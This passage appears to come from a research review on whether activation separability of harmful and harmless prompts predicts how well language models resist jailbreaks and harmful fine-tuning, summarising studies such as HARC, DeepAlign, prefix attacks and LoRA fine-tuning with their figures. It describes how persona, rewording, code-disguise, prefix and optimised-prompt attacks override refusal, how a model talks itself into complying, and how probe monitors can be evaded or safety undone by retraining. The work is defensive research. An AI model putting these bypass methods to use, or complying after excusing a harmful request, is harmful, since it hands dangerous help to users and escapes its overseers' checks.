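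The chains of thought suggest that recognition faded before the model answered. A model might write that a request to steal credit card details was illegal, then that the user was probably a security professional testing defences. Yong and Bach measured the internal signal for perceived harmfulness in one such model and found that it fell after excuses like this, while the signal for compliance rose. When they strengthened the harmfulness signal immediately after the excuse, refusals returned. Recognition could therefore still produce refusal in this model, but only if it lasted until the answer. A probe that read only the prompt would miss the change.

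### A safer system or a safer model

If a model recognises a harmful request but doesn't refuse it, another program can use that recognition to cut off the reply. Zhao and colleagues built such a program, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's activation for it lies nearer the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads only text.

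Since those prompts had already got past Qwen2's refusals, the model's and the guard's failure rates multiply. If persuasion worked on 40% of harmful requests and the guard caught 75% of the successful prompts, 10% of requests would get through. The model's own attack success rate would still be 40%, and anyone who downloaded its weights could run it without the guard.

A company that controls access to its model can rely on an external check of the model's activations, which makes the deployed system safer without making the model itself safer. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports probes with up to 99% accuracy on activations from before the reply, including cases where the model went on to comply. A small detector that combines signals from several layers kept its accuracy above 94% under attack.

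The signal can come from a different model than the one it protects. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, trained Qwen2.5-14B to refuse with DPO and then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions. The fine-tuning raised the average success rate of two kinds of jailbreak from 5.8% to 50.0%. They then passed the finished exchanges through a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained a probe on that model's activations to flag harmful replies. Replacing the flagged replies with refusals lowered the rate to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. The system became about as safe as before the fine-tuning even though Qwen2.5-14B had not changed, and the probe's success does not show how well Qwen2.5-14B separated the prompts.

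Such a system can be more accurate when it reads text instead of activations. On complete replies from the 32-billion-parameter model, Guan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.982 for their best probe and 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, which reads only text. The probes' main advantage is that they need little extra computation, because they can reuse activations that the model computes anyway. Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as one of the probes. The researchers did not test the safeguard against attackers who knew about it, and they cite work in which attackers disguised activations to evade such defences.

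### HARC's map of three kinds of jailbreak

External guards don't change the model's own link between recognition and refusal. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), released in July 2026, fine-tunes the model to strengthen that link.

The method uses four directions. Following the earlier work, the researchers extracted two of them at the prompt, with harmfulness taken at the last instruction token and refusal at the template tokens after it. They used 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations, so differences in wording between the two sources may have influenced the directions.

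The other two directions come from the model's reply. The researchers averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of reply: ordinary helpful replies, refusals, and harmful replies obtained by ablating the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction runs from the helpful average to the harmful average, and the refusal direction runs from the harmful average to the refusal average.

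In Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt directions for harmfulness and refusal were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in later layers. Three types of successful jailbreak produced different patterns at layer 27.

| Type of attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording the request to sound innocent | Below zero | High | High |
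| Hiding the request in code | Close to harmless prompts | Close to harmless prompts | Weaker |

Persona attacks fit the two-step view best, because recognition persists while refusal drops. Rewording is harder to explain, because the model complies even though recognition drops and the refusal signal stays high. A high score on the refusal direction is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two attacks were less clearly separated, since both persona and reworded prompts had moderate to high scores on both directions.

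The harmfulness signal returned during the reply for both of these attacks. The researchers think the refusal signal also returned, but too late to stop an answer the model had already begun. Attackers exploit this weakness more directly when they write the opening words of the reply themselves. However, the reply's refusal direction was also active when the model complied, so it may measure something other than an intention to refuse.

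Patterns measured on one model may also not hold for a near-identical one. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave small models the same safety training after separate pretraining runs on the same data. In only 27% of pairs did the same attack template, out of 91, work best on both models. When the two models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of the later training examples, the figure was 67%.

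### How HARC trains the model

Let p_harm be the cosine between a prompt's activation and the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, and p_ref the cosine with the refusal direction at the template token. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where the margin m is 0.5. This is a hinge loss, which means that each term falls as its cosine rises and stays at zero once the cosine reaches the margin. A harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all from the refusal term. For a harmless prompt, the loss is

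max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref),

which penalises any positive score. The same kind of loss applies to the two directions in the reply. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and discourage changes to its replies to harmless ones.

*HARC* reports that average attack success fell 4.67-fold on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.430 to 0.092, and 4.75-fold on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.632 to 0.133. A language model scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, so these figures are not the share of attacks that succeeded. A value of 0.092 could mean that 9% of replies complied fully and the rest refused, or that 37% scored 2, the level for a warning or general information, and the rest refused.

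The average covers four attacks, and the gains were uneven. On Llama, the score for persuasion attacks fell from 0.655 to 0.010, but the score for requests hidden in code fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The model's refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts dropped from 10.9% to 3.5%, so the gains did not come from refusing more harmless requests. DPO's attack score on Llama (0.067) was lower than HARC's, but DPO refused 48.8% of the safe prompts.

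### Does HARC isolate the link?

HARC's loss contains no term that makes refusal depend on harmfulness. Its two terms are added together, so raising p_ref by 0.1 lowers the loss by the same amount whether p_harm is high or low, as long as p_ref is below the margin. The terms are connected only because both apply to prompts the researchers labelled harmful. A loss designed to link recognition to refusal might instead penalise the amount by which p_harm exceeds p_ref, although a model could also reduce that penalty by recognising less harm.

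The loss also trains for separability. If it reached zero, every harmful training prompt would have a cosine of at least 0.5 with each prompt direction, and every harmless one would have a cosine of zero or less. Either direction would then separate the training prompts perfectly. Someone who believes separation itself protects models could therefore cite HARC's results as support. HARC might work like the earlier two-feature model, in which widening the refusal gap made attacks less successful even though the topic feature had no influence on refusal.

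The ablation experiments, in which the researchers trained the model without some parts of the loss, help show how much each part contributed to the results. The table gives the mean attack score over three attacks (persuasion, rewording and code), with the refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts in brackets.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 (10.9%) | 0.631 (9.1%) |
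| Refusal training | 0.180 (23.9%) | 0.312 (33.9%) |
| Refusal training and preserving harmless replies | 0.233 (6.5%) | 0.400 (9.6%) |
| The same, with prompt directions | 0.120 (3.9%) | 0.147 (5.7%) |
| The same, with reply directions | 0.113 (7.8%) | 0.217 (10.4%) |
| Full method | 0.120 (3.5%) | 0.173 (2.6%) |

Refusal training combined with preserving harmless replies accounts for about 70% of the full method's improvement on Llama and half of it on Qwen. Adding the direction losses cuts the attack score by a further factor of 1.9 on Llama and 2.3 on Qwen. These factors are a fairer estimate of the losses' contribution than the headline figures, which also include the effect of ordinary refusal training.

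The direction losses seem to help. They lower attack scores and, in the full method, over-refusal too, so the model now behaves more differently on harmful and harmless requests. Robustness alone is a weak reason to use directions at both the prompt and the reply, since prompt directions by themselves did as well on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. However, the ablations come from single training runs, and differences as small as 0.113 against 0.120 could easily be noise.

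None of this shows that coupling is responsible, because every variant with a direction loss raises the harmfulness and refusal signals together. If raising the refusal signal alone worked equally well, the link to recognition would be unnecessary. Every trained variant also includes refusal training, so the experiments can't show whether the direction losses would work without it.

Some geometric evidence suggests a closer link between recognition and refusal. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more similar in the layers HARC targeted and in later layers. In the model's representations, persona and reworded prompts also moved towards the plain harmful prompts. But more similar directions do not show that recognition now causes refusal, because the training strengthened both signals on the same prompts.

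Requests hidden in code stayed close to harmless prompts. *HARC* attributes this to the loss, on the grounds that activations at right angles to the two directions give it almost nothing to work with. The mathematics points the other way. The gradient of a cosine p with respect to an activation h has length

√(1 − p²)/‖h‖,

which for a given length of h is greatest when p is zero. A likelier reason is that the training data contained no prompts from this attack. What the model learned from plain harmful requests may have carried over to attacks that already resembled them in some way, but not to code. Even so, on both models the full method scored lower on the code attack than refusal training with preserved harmless replies (0.290 against 0.390 on Llama). Some of its benefit therefore seems to come from something other than moving disguised requests into the harmful region.

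The gains are also easy to reverse for anyone who can retrain the model. Retraining on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, roughly as many as it took to undo ordinary refusal training. The researchers attribute this to HARC altering only a few directions, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but leaves an attacker little to undo.

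## Does separability predict resistance to jailbreaks?

If separation protects a model, successful jailbreaks should mostly produce activations that resemble those of harmless prompts. Researchers can test this within a single model, where size, pretraining and safety training are constant, whereas differences in these factors could explain a correlation across models. Some attacks do succeed this way, but others work even though a probe still classifies the request as harmful.

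### Successful jailbreaks look more like harmless prompts

In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, successful jailbreaks had moved farther towards harmless prompts than failed ones. The table shows average distances from the centre of the harmless prompts, with failed jailbreaks first and successful ones second. Harmful prompts without a jailbreak were 54 to 85 from that centre, depending on the model. Besides GCG, the attacks were AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, which has another language model rewrite the request.

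| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

The successful jailbreaks were closer to the harmless prompts in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Some of these averages are based on very few prompts. For example, AutoDAN succeeded only once in 100 attempts on Llama-3-8B.

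However, a prompt's position alone does not determine whether the attack succeeds. In all four models, PAIR's failed prompts were closer to the harmless centre than the successful prompts from GCG and AutoDAN were. PAIR's rewriting may sometimes remove the harmful content. The model would then give an unrelated answer, which the study counts as a failed attack.

The researchers also changed the attacks to reward movement towards the harmless centre. With GCG, this raised the attack success rate from 41% to 69% on Llama-2-7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2-13B. With AutoDAN, the rate rose from 2% to 9% on Llama-3-8B but fell from 60% to 46% on Gemma-7B. The researchers attribute the mixed results to AutoDAN's reliance on random search, which did not follow the new objective well.

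The GCG result is stronger evidence than the averages because the researchers set out to move the prompts and success then rose. But movement alone was not enough. On Llama-2-7B, the modified attack's failed prompts ended up closer to the harmless centre (a distance of 32.6) than ordinary GCG's successful ones (45.5). It is also unclear what the movement represents, because the line runs from prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer. A shift along it could mean a weaker harmfulness signal, a weaker refusal signal or both.

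*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) looked at harmfulness more directly. It applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful prompts and studied the effective types in four models. To find a harmfulness direction, it compared each harmful prompt with a harmless version that kept most of its words and sentence structure. It measured how closely the activation at the end of the prompt aligned with that direction.

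Successful jailbreaks lowered this alignment in most of the models, but the size of the drop did not track the success rate. Hiding a request among poetry-writing tasks produced one of the largest drops but worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna-13B. Casting the model as an unscrupulous confidant produced a smaller drop but worked 97% of the time on Qwen1.5-14B. Ball and colleagues conclude that suppressing the harmfulness signal may not be the only way jailbreaks succeed. Since they averaged the signal over successful jailbreaks only, their results can't show whether the signal distinguishes successful jailbreaks from failed ones of the same type.

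### Disguised requests and long replies

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct could separate harmful from harmless prompts when both were disguised. They wrote harmless versions of harmful requests from AdvBench and applied the same disguise to both, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the disguise. One disguise presented the request as a programming task, and the other scrambled it for the model to reconstruct. The probes were almost perfect on the plain prompts but only about 80% accurate on the disguised ones.

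Weaker separation does not fully explain why these attacks worked. The disguised harmful prompts in the test had all jailbroken the model, yet the probe still classified about four fifths of the prompts correctly. The probe was trained on at most about 100 examples, so more data might have raised its accuracy. The attacks may have worked because the model detected the harm less reliably than the probe did. The probe was trained on disguised prompts, while the model's safety training may have included few of them.

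The researchers next trained separate probes at each position in the model's replies. The probes' accuracy fell after the point where the harmful details began, even though a harmful reply reveals more as it goes on and so should become easier to recognise. Similarly, once a harmful reply had started, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the reply's second to eighth tokens about as much probability as the base model did, despite its safety training.

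Zhang and colleagues designed a training method, DeepAlign, to correct this. For each harmful request, a model writes a harmless version with similar wording, and the model to be trained answers it. The training text then joins the harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and the rest of the harmless answer. This teaches the model to recover after starting a harmful answer.

Let h be an activation from the model during training, and h_bad the original model's activation on the same text. Let h_safe be the original model's activation on the harmless request and answer. The main part of the loss is

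−cos(h, h_safe − h_bad),

which is lowest when h points in the direction that leads from the harmful state to the safe one. The researchers apply it to the last few tokens of the harmful opening and to the safe continuation, with a separate weight for each. Another term keeps activations on harmless conversations close to those of the original model.

After training, probes separated harmful from harmless replies better, especially late in long replies. The model processed the same conversations before and after training, so the improvement came from the model rather than the text. Attack success fell too, from 90% to 0% for requests disguised as programming tasks and from 94% to 0% for requests disguised by scrambling. The model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests that sounded harmful (10.1%, down from 11.9%).

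The researchers removed parts of the loss one at a time to see which mattered. The table shows how successful three attacks were. Activation editing pushes the model's activations across a boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. FLRT optimises a long prompt so that the model's internal states resemble those of a copy trained to comply.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Programming disguise | Activation editing | FLRT |
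|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 67% | 95% |
| Full DeepAlign | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| Target is h_safe alone | 53% | 9% | 92% |
| Target is away from h_bad alone | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| No loss on the harmful opening | 86% | 71% | 96% |
| No loss on the safe continuation | 30% | 24% | 92% |

(The FLRT figure for the original model comes from 520 requests, and the others come from 100 requests and a variant of the attack.)

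All four reduced versions had lower separability than full DeepAlign and were far more vulnerable to FLRT. Zhang and colleagues measured separability on conversations from FLRT attacks, so it is most relevant to the FLRT column and a poor guide to the other two. The version that used h_safe alone resisted activation editing about as well as the full method, while two of the other reduced versions did no better than the original model.

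This is good evidence that separability and resistance can increase or decrease together within one model. It does not show that separation caused the resistance, because the loss pushes activations towards states from which the model writes safe text and could have caused both. Activation editing worked on the original model, which suggests that an activation's position relative to the boundary affects behaviour, although moving it across the boundary could also weaken the refusal signal.

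### Harm that is readable earlier in the prompt

A model may have represented the harm in a prompt even if a probe gives the last token a low score. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last prompt token of plain requests in three models. The probes detected about 95% of new harmful requests. When Doda put the same requests inside jailbreak templates, the detection rate fell to 87% for Mistral-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 64% for OLMo3-7B. Larger probes did not reliably improve detection.

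Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks. The same probe detected all 279 when it read the request's own tokens. The signal had faded by the end of the prompt, where this kind of monitor normally reads it.

That result is weaker than it looks because the probe was unreliable at earlier tokens. When one high score anywhere in the prompt counted as a detection, the probe flagged every jailbreak but also every safe prompt in XSTest. Doda therefore fitted two statistical models of how activations change over a prompt, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. Comparing each prompt with both models caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest's safe prompts. But the test had no harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the method may have partly detected the templates. The detection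 rates also don't show which jailbreaks the language models would have obeyed.

### Attacks that leave the prompt unchanged

Prefix attacks start the model's answer with an agreeable phrase and leave the request unchanged. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested one on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench. The attack cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate from 1.00 to 0.03. A linear probe on the last prompt token gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the prompts that the model now answered, compared with 0.966 for refused prompts and 0.055 for harmless ones.

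The attack cannot change these scores because its prefix comes after the prompt, and a language model of this kind computes each token's activation only from that token and the ones before it. The prompt's activations are therefore identical with and without the attack. The similarity between 0.975 and 0.966 is not a separate finding, because the two groups are largely the same prompts. The model refused almost nothing under the attack, so Kwon used the harmful prompts without the prefix as the refused group.

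The experiment shows that a model can have excellent separation at the prompt and almost no resistance to this attack. The result was similar in four small models.

| Model | Probe AUROC | Refusal without prefix | Refusal with prefix | Harm score of answered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.996 | 100% | 3% | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.000 | 98% | 5% | 0.981 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.990 | 63% | 0% | 0.958 |
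| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 0.998 | 100% | 0% | 0.907 |

SmolLM2 refused far fewer harmful prompts than the others even without an attack, although its AUROC was nearly as high. These figures come from the easy contrast between AdvBench and Alpaca. On XSTest, the Qwen2.5-1.5B probe's AUROC was 0.79.

Kwon is a single independent researcher, and the main experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Two larger models resisted somewhat better, with refusal falling from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% on the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Both had an AUROC of 1.00, so separation does not explain why they resisted better than Qwen2.5-3B. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* also provides evidence that models can comply while harm remains readable, and it covers seven open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

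### Does the strength of the harm signal still matter?

The full-strength attack succeeded on almost every prompt, so harm scores had little variation to predict. Kwon therefore used a weaker prefix, under which Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 prompts and answered 29. The model was more likely to refuse prompts with higher harm scores, with an AUROC of 0.63 at layer 12 and 0.72 at the best layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words barely predicted refusal (AUROC 0.50 to 0.54).

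With 70 prompts, the standard error of the 0.63 is about 0.07, so it is roughly two standard errors above chance. The 0.72 is probably too high, because picking the best of many layers favours lucky results. A probe trained to predict the outcome reached about 0.85, so the activations contained relevant information besides harmfulness.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the harmfulness signal matters. Kwon added the harmfulness direction to the reply's activations while the full-strength prefix was in place. This restored refusal on 48% of harmful prompts, compared with an average of 14% for random directions of the same size. Individual random directions restored between 0% and 60%, so at least one did better than the harmfulness direction. In a repeat with a harmfulness direction computed from separate prompts, that direction restored refusal on 42% and random directions averaged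 13%.

Adding the direction during the first half of the reply worked as well as adding it throughout, but adding it during the second half restored only 6% of refusals, even at double strength. Kwon also added the full difference between the model's average early-reply states without the prefix and with it. This restored 74% of refusals on new prompts, compared with 0% for a random direction. The harmfulness direction seems to be only part of what the model needs in order to refuse.

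The prefix seems to work mainly because language models tend to continue text consistently, and it may not disable a safety mechanism at all. After an agreeable opening, a helpful answer is the natural continuation, and the model's recognition of harm isn't strong enough to prevent it. When Kwon stopped the early reply from attending to the prefix, the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18% in the chat model. It also fell from 64% to 25% in the base model, which had no refusal training.

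### Changing refusal without changing recognition

Prompts themselves could also be changed in ways that weaken refusal but not recognition. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, describe when this is possible. Let y be a direction in the model's final activations that marks the change from refusing to answering. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of small input changes on those activations. The input change with the greatest effect on the model's behaviour is then Jᵀy. Some of it may also alter how harmful the request appears to the model. If P keeps only that part, what remains is

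R = Jᵀy − P(Jᵀy).

Chen and colleagues call R a refusal-escape direction. If R isn't zero, a small change along it makes the model more likely to answer but, to a first approximation, doesn't change its estimate of harm.

Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂. The model's harm reading is x₁, and its refusal score is x₁ + 0.5x₂. Lowering x₂ by 4 reduces the refusal score by 2 but doesn't change the harm reading, so a probe on x₁ would work just as well after the attack, as in the earlier two-feature model. To remove this weakness, refusal would have to depend on the input only through the harm reading. Chen and colleagues argue that this could conflict with preserving helpful answers.

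The theory assumes that inputs can change continuously, but a user has to choose whole tokens, so an escape direction does not guarantee that a working jailbreak exists. In the experiments, though, the shifts from refusing to answering in successful jailbreaks aligned largely with the part of the behaviour signal that the harm reading did not explain.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

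If all jailbreaks worked by moving prompts along one axis, a probe that predicted success for some attacks should also work on new ones. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 types of attack and 300 harmful prompts. They trained probes on five models to predict from the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. Since all the underlying requests were harmful, these probes detect signs of a successful jailbreak rather than harmfulness.

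On attack types seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for the other two. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn. On the left-out attacks, the linear probes' average accuracy ranged from 41% on Qwen2.5-7B to 79% on Ministral-8B, and their accuracy on individual attacks was often below chance.

The good results on familiar attacks may come partly from recognising the type of attack. On Ministral-8B, the median attack worked 26% of the time and the best one over 90%, so a probe that identified the best attack could usually predict success without learning why it worked. Ball and colleagues found that activations cluster by jailbreak type, so a probe could probably identify the attack from them. The low accuracy on new attacks could also be partly due to a shift in scores rather than a worse ranking.

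Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features, many of them non-linear. They also used their probes to push activations away from predicted jailbreak success. This lowered the models' average compliance with plain harmful requests from 21% to 15% with linear probes and to 5% with small neural networks. The networks may have found features that linear probes miss, but the interventions also differed. The linear one added a fixed direction to the activations, while the non-linear one adjusted them repeatedly for each input.

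Ball and colleagues found that attacks had more in common. For each jailbreak type, they calculated the average difference between activations with and without the jailbreak. Subtracting one type's difference vector blocked most previously successful jailbreaks of other types. On Qwen1.5-14B, no more than 0.5% of these jailbreaks still worked on average, whichever type's vector was subtracted, compared with 61% for a random vector.

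The two findings are compatible. Jailbreaks may share a component that weakens refusal, so subtracting it helps against many of them. Whether a particular attempt succeeds could still depend on details that differ between attacks, and the probes had to learn those details.

### Hidden harm and overridden recognition

Separability can fail to predict jailbreak success because an attack may lower the refusal rate in either of two ways. In the earlier formula for that rate, ab + (1 − a)c, a is the share of harmful requests the model recognises, and b is the share of recognised requests it refuses. An attack may lower a by making the model represent a harmful request more like a harmless one. Or it may lower b, so that the model still represents the harm but answers anyway.

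Prefix attacks are the clearest case of a model recognising harm but complying anyway. Persona attacks often seem to work the same way, since Ball and colleagues measured only a small drop in harmfulness for the confidant role and *HARC* reports a high harmfulness signal for personas. Disguises such as code hide at least some of the harm. Optimised text is harder to classify, because the movement that GCG produces could reflect weaker recognition, weaker refusal or both.

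The classification also depends on the probe. A jailbreak that Doda's probe misses at the last token counts as hidden, but it might count as overridden if a reliable probe could detect the harm a few tokens earlier. To classify an attack fairly, researchers would need to put harmful and harmless requests in the same wrapper, choose a cutoff that rarely flags the harmless ones, and test the probe separately on successful and failed attempts. If the probe flagged 70 of 100 successful jailbreaks with few false alarms, recognition was probably overridden in most of those 70. The other 30 might be hidden, or the model might have recognized the harm in a way that this probe couldn't detect.

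A separability score on plain prompts doesn't directly measure a model's weakness to disguised prompts or to prefix attacks. Measuring separability again on disguised prompts would show how much harm the disguise hides, and training that restores the separation might help against that attack. Further separation at the prompt is of little use against prefix attacks, since the models in Kwon's tests already had nearly perfect scores. A monitor that reads the prompt, however, can catch a prefix attack as easily as the plain request, but it may miss a request whose harm is well hidden.

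## Does separability predict resistance to fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can alter both the activations a prompt produces and how later layers use them. Harmful and harmless prompts might stay separable even after a model stops refusing, which researchers can check by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. There is much weaker evidence that separability measured before fine-tuning predicts which models will keep refusing. Testing this prediction requires comparing several models.

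### Separation that outlasts refusal

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* provides the most detailed evidence that separation survives fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned six aligned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on between 5 and 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, with three runs for each amount of data. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them.

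Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained linear probes at four depths in each model on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They then froze the probes and applied them to the same prompts in the damaged model. A frozen probe works only if the original direction still separates the prompts, whereas a new probe could adapt to the changes from fine-tuning. Both kinds of prompt came from the same dataset, which avoids the differences that make AdvBench and Alpaca so easy to tell apart.

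Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and none after training on 100 harmful examples. Yet the frozen probes' AUROC stayed between 0.892 and 0.997 across the Llama runs. Across all six models after training on 100 examples, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, compared with 0.834 to 0.846 for a classifier based on word counts. The probes scored higher than this classifier in 67 of 72 combinations of model, layer and run.

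These scores are somewhat inflated because the probes had seen the test prompts during training. In a further test on Llama with new prompts, AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942. The low end was hardly better than the 0.813 reached by word counts alone, but the separation did persist on new prompts. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning had little effect on models' internal judgement of harmfulness.

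*Q-realign* (2026) reports the opposite trend. After fine-tuning, separation fell markedly at each layer and harmful behaviour increased. The two results may be compatible, because AUROC changes little when a wide gap narrows. If the gap between two bell curves shrinks from 6σ to 3σ, AUROC falls only from almost 1 to 0.98.

For three of the six models, the researchers also trained and tested probes on the base version, giving both versions the same input tokens. Probes on the base models scored above 0.9 at every depth, only 0.026 to 0.043 below those on the aligned versions. The researchers conclude that the surviving separation is a property of the pretrained representation.

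Since a model can score this high without any safety training, a high score after fine-tuning is no evidence that refusal has survived. It is less clear whether fine-tuning erased the extra separation that alignment had added, because the damaged models' scores came from frozen probes and the base models' scores came from new ones. Training new probes on the damaged models would show whether separation had dropped back to the base level.

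### Why the probe's old cutoff failed

The frozen probes still ranked most prompts correctly, but many could no longer classify them accurately at the original cutoff. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.95 and was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 combinations.

A shift in all the scores can cause this. Suppose harmful and harmless scores form two bell curves 4σ apart, with the cutoff halfway between them. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3σ, the order doesn't change and AUROC stays at 0.998. But only 16% of harmful prompts now score above the cutoff, and accuracy falls from 98% to 58%.

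Similarly, accuracy in the damaged models tended to be lower the further the scores had moved (a rank correlation of −0.80). On a test set with two harmful prompts for every harmless one, accuracy fell as low as 0.33, the same as labelling every prompt harmless. In those cases the harmful prompts had moved to the harmless side of the old boundary, though most still scored higher than the harmless prompts.

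Developers who want to use a probe as a monitor can reset its cutoff after fine-tuning, using only harmless prompts. On new prompts in the damaged Llama models, this raised average accuracy from 0.60 to 0.71, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. Resetting the cutoff did not make the models refuse harmful prompts again.

### Restoring refusal with the original activations

The researchers used activation patching to find where the damage took effect. At a single layer, they replaced all of the damaged model's activations with the original model's, for the prompt and for each new token of the reply. In the 32-layer Llama model, the refusal rate was at most 5% after patching layer 12 and between 77% and 91% after patching layer 15. Patching in the original model's activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect, so the patch did not make the model refuse everything.

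The layers above 15 were still damaged in this experiment, but they produced refusals once they received the original activations. Together with the shift in probe scores, this suggests one way a model could stop refusing harmful prompts while still separating them from harmless ones. Fine-tuning may move harmful prompts out of the region that triggers refusals in later layers. If harmless prompts move too, the two groups remain separable. Refusal would then depend on where the harmful prompts lie, which AUROC does not measure.

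A shift along a single direction can't be the whole explanation, at least in Llama. Adding back only the refusal direction raised the refusal rate to 37% at best. In a Qwen model, one version of this repair restored refusal of harmful requests to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.

### Freezing the layers that seemed to matter

Because patching in original activations at a certain depth restored refusal, the researchers tested whether freezing the layers up to that depth would protect it. They froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama, which include the depth where patching worked, and fine-tuned only the layers above. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the model instead. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model refused after fine-tuning.

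| Training data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Top 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 5 harmful and 95 ordinary examples | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 harmful and 85 ordinary examples | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |

With 100 harmful examples, freezing failed in all six models, each frozen up to its own measured depth. Fine-tuning changed the unfrozen layers so that they overrode the intact ones below them. When the researchers repeated the patching experiment on the frozen Llama models, refusal returned at about layer 27 instead of layer 15. The original patching experiment had found one place where refusal could be restored after one kind of training, but it had not shown that training must change that place to remove refusal.

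Refusal rates somewhat understate how useful the freeze was. Across the six models, the share of replies that a safety classifier rated safe even though they contained no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Many of these replies restated the request and then called it illegal or unethical.

Freezing worked well when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. With five harmful examples and 95 ordinary ones, the model kept most of its refusals and still learned the ordinary task. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer data could therefore use freezing to guard against accidental contamination, but it offers little protection against someone who controls the data and can add more harmful examples. The researchers also tested a repair that removes part of the weight change after fine-tuning. It restored refusal in some settings, but an attacker who knows about such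 a repair can defeat it.

### Fine-tuning on harmless data

A loss of refusal is harder to explain after harmless training than after training on harmful examples, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca to fine-tune the standard Llama-3.1-8B chat model and two versions they had given extra safety training. The table shows attack success on plain harmful requests.

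| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Before | After training all weights | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |

The version with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the standard model before fine-tuning but less safe afterwards, under both methods, so a low initial attack success rate was a poor predictor of resistance. Training all the weights also damaged general ability, lowering the same version's score on the MMLU exam questions from 66% to 52%, while LoRA raised it slightly.

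To see how fine-tuning had affected refusal inside the model, Guo and colleagues converted each layer's activations into scores for possible next words, as the last layer normally does. They compared the highest-scoring word typical of refusals with the highest-scoring one typical of compliance. In the safe model, the refusal word scored higher by the last layers. After fine-tuning, its score still rose through the middle and later layers, but the compliance word's score rose earlier and ended higher. The researchers conclude that the model still carries safety information but no longer routes it to a refusal.

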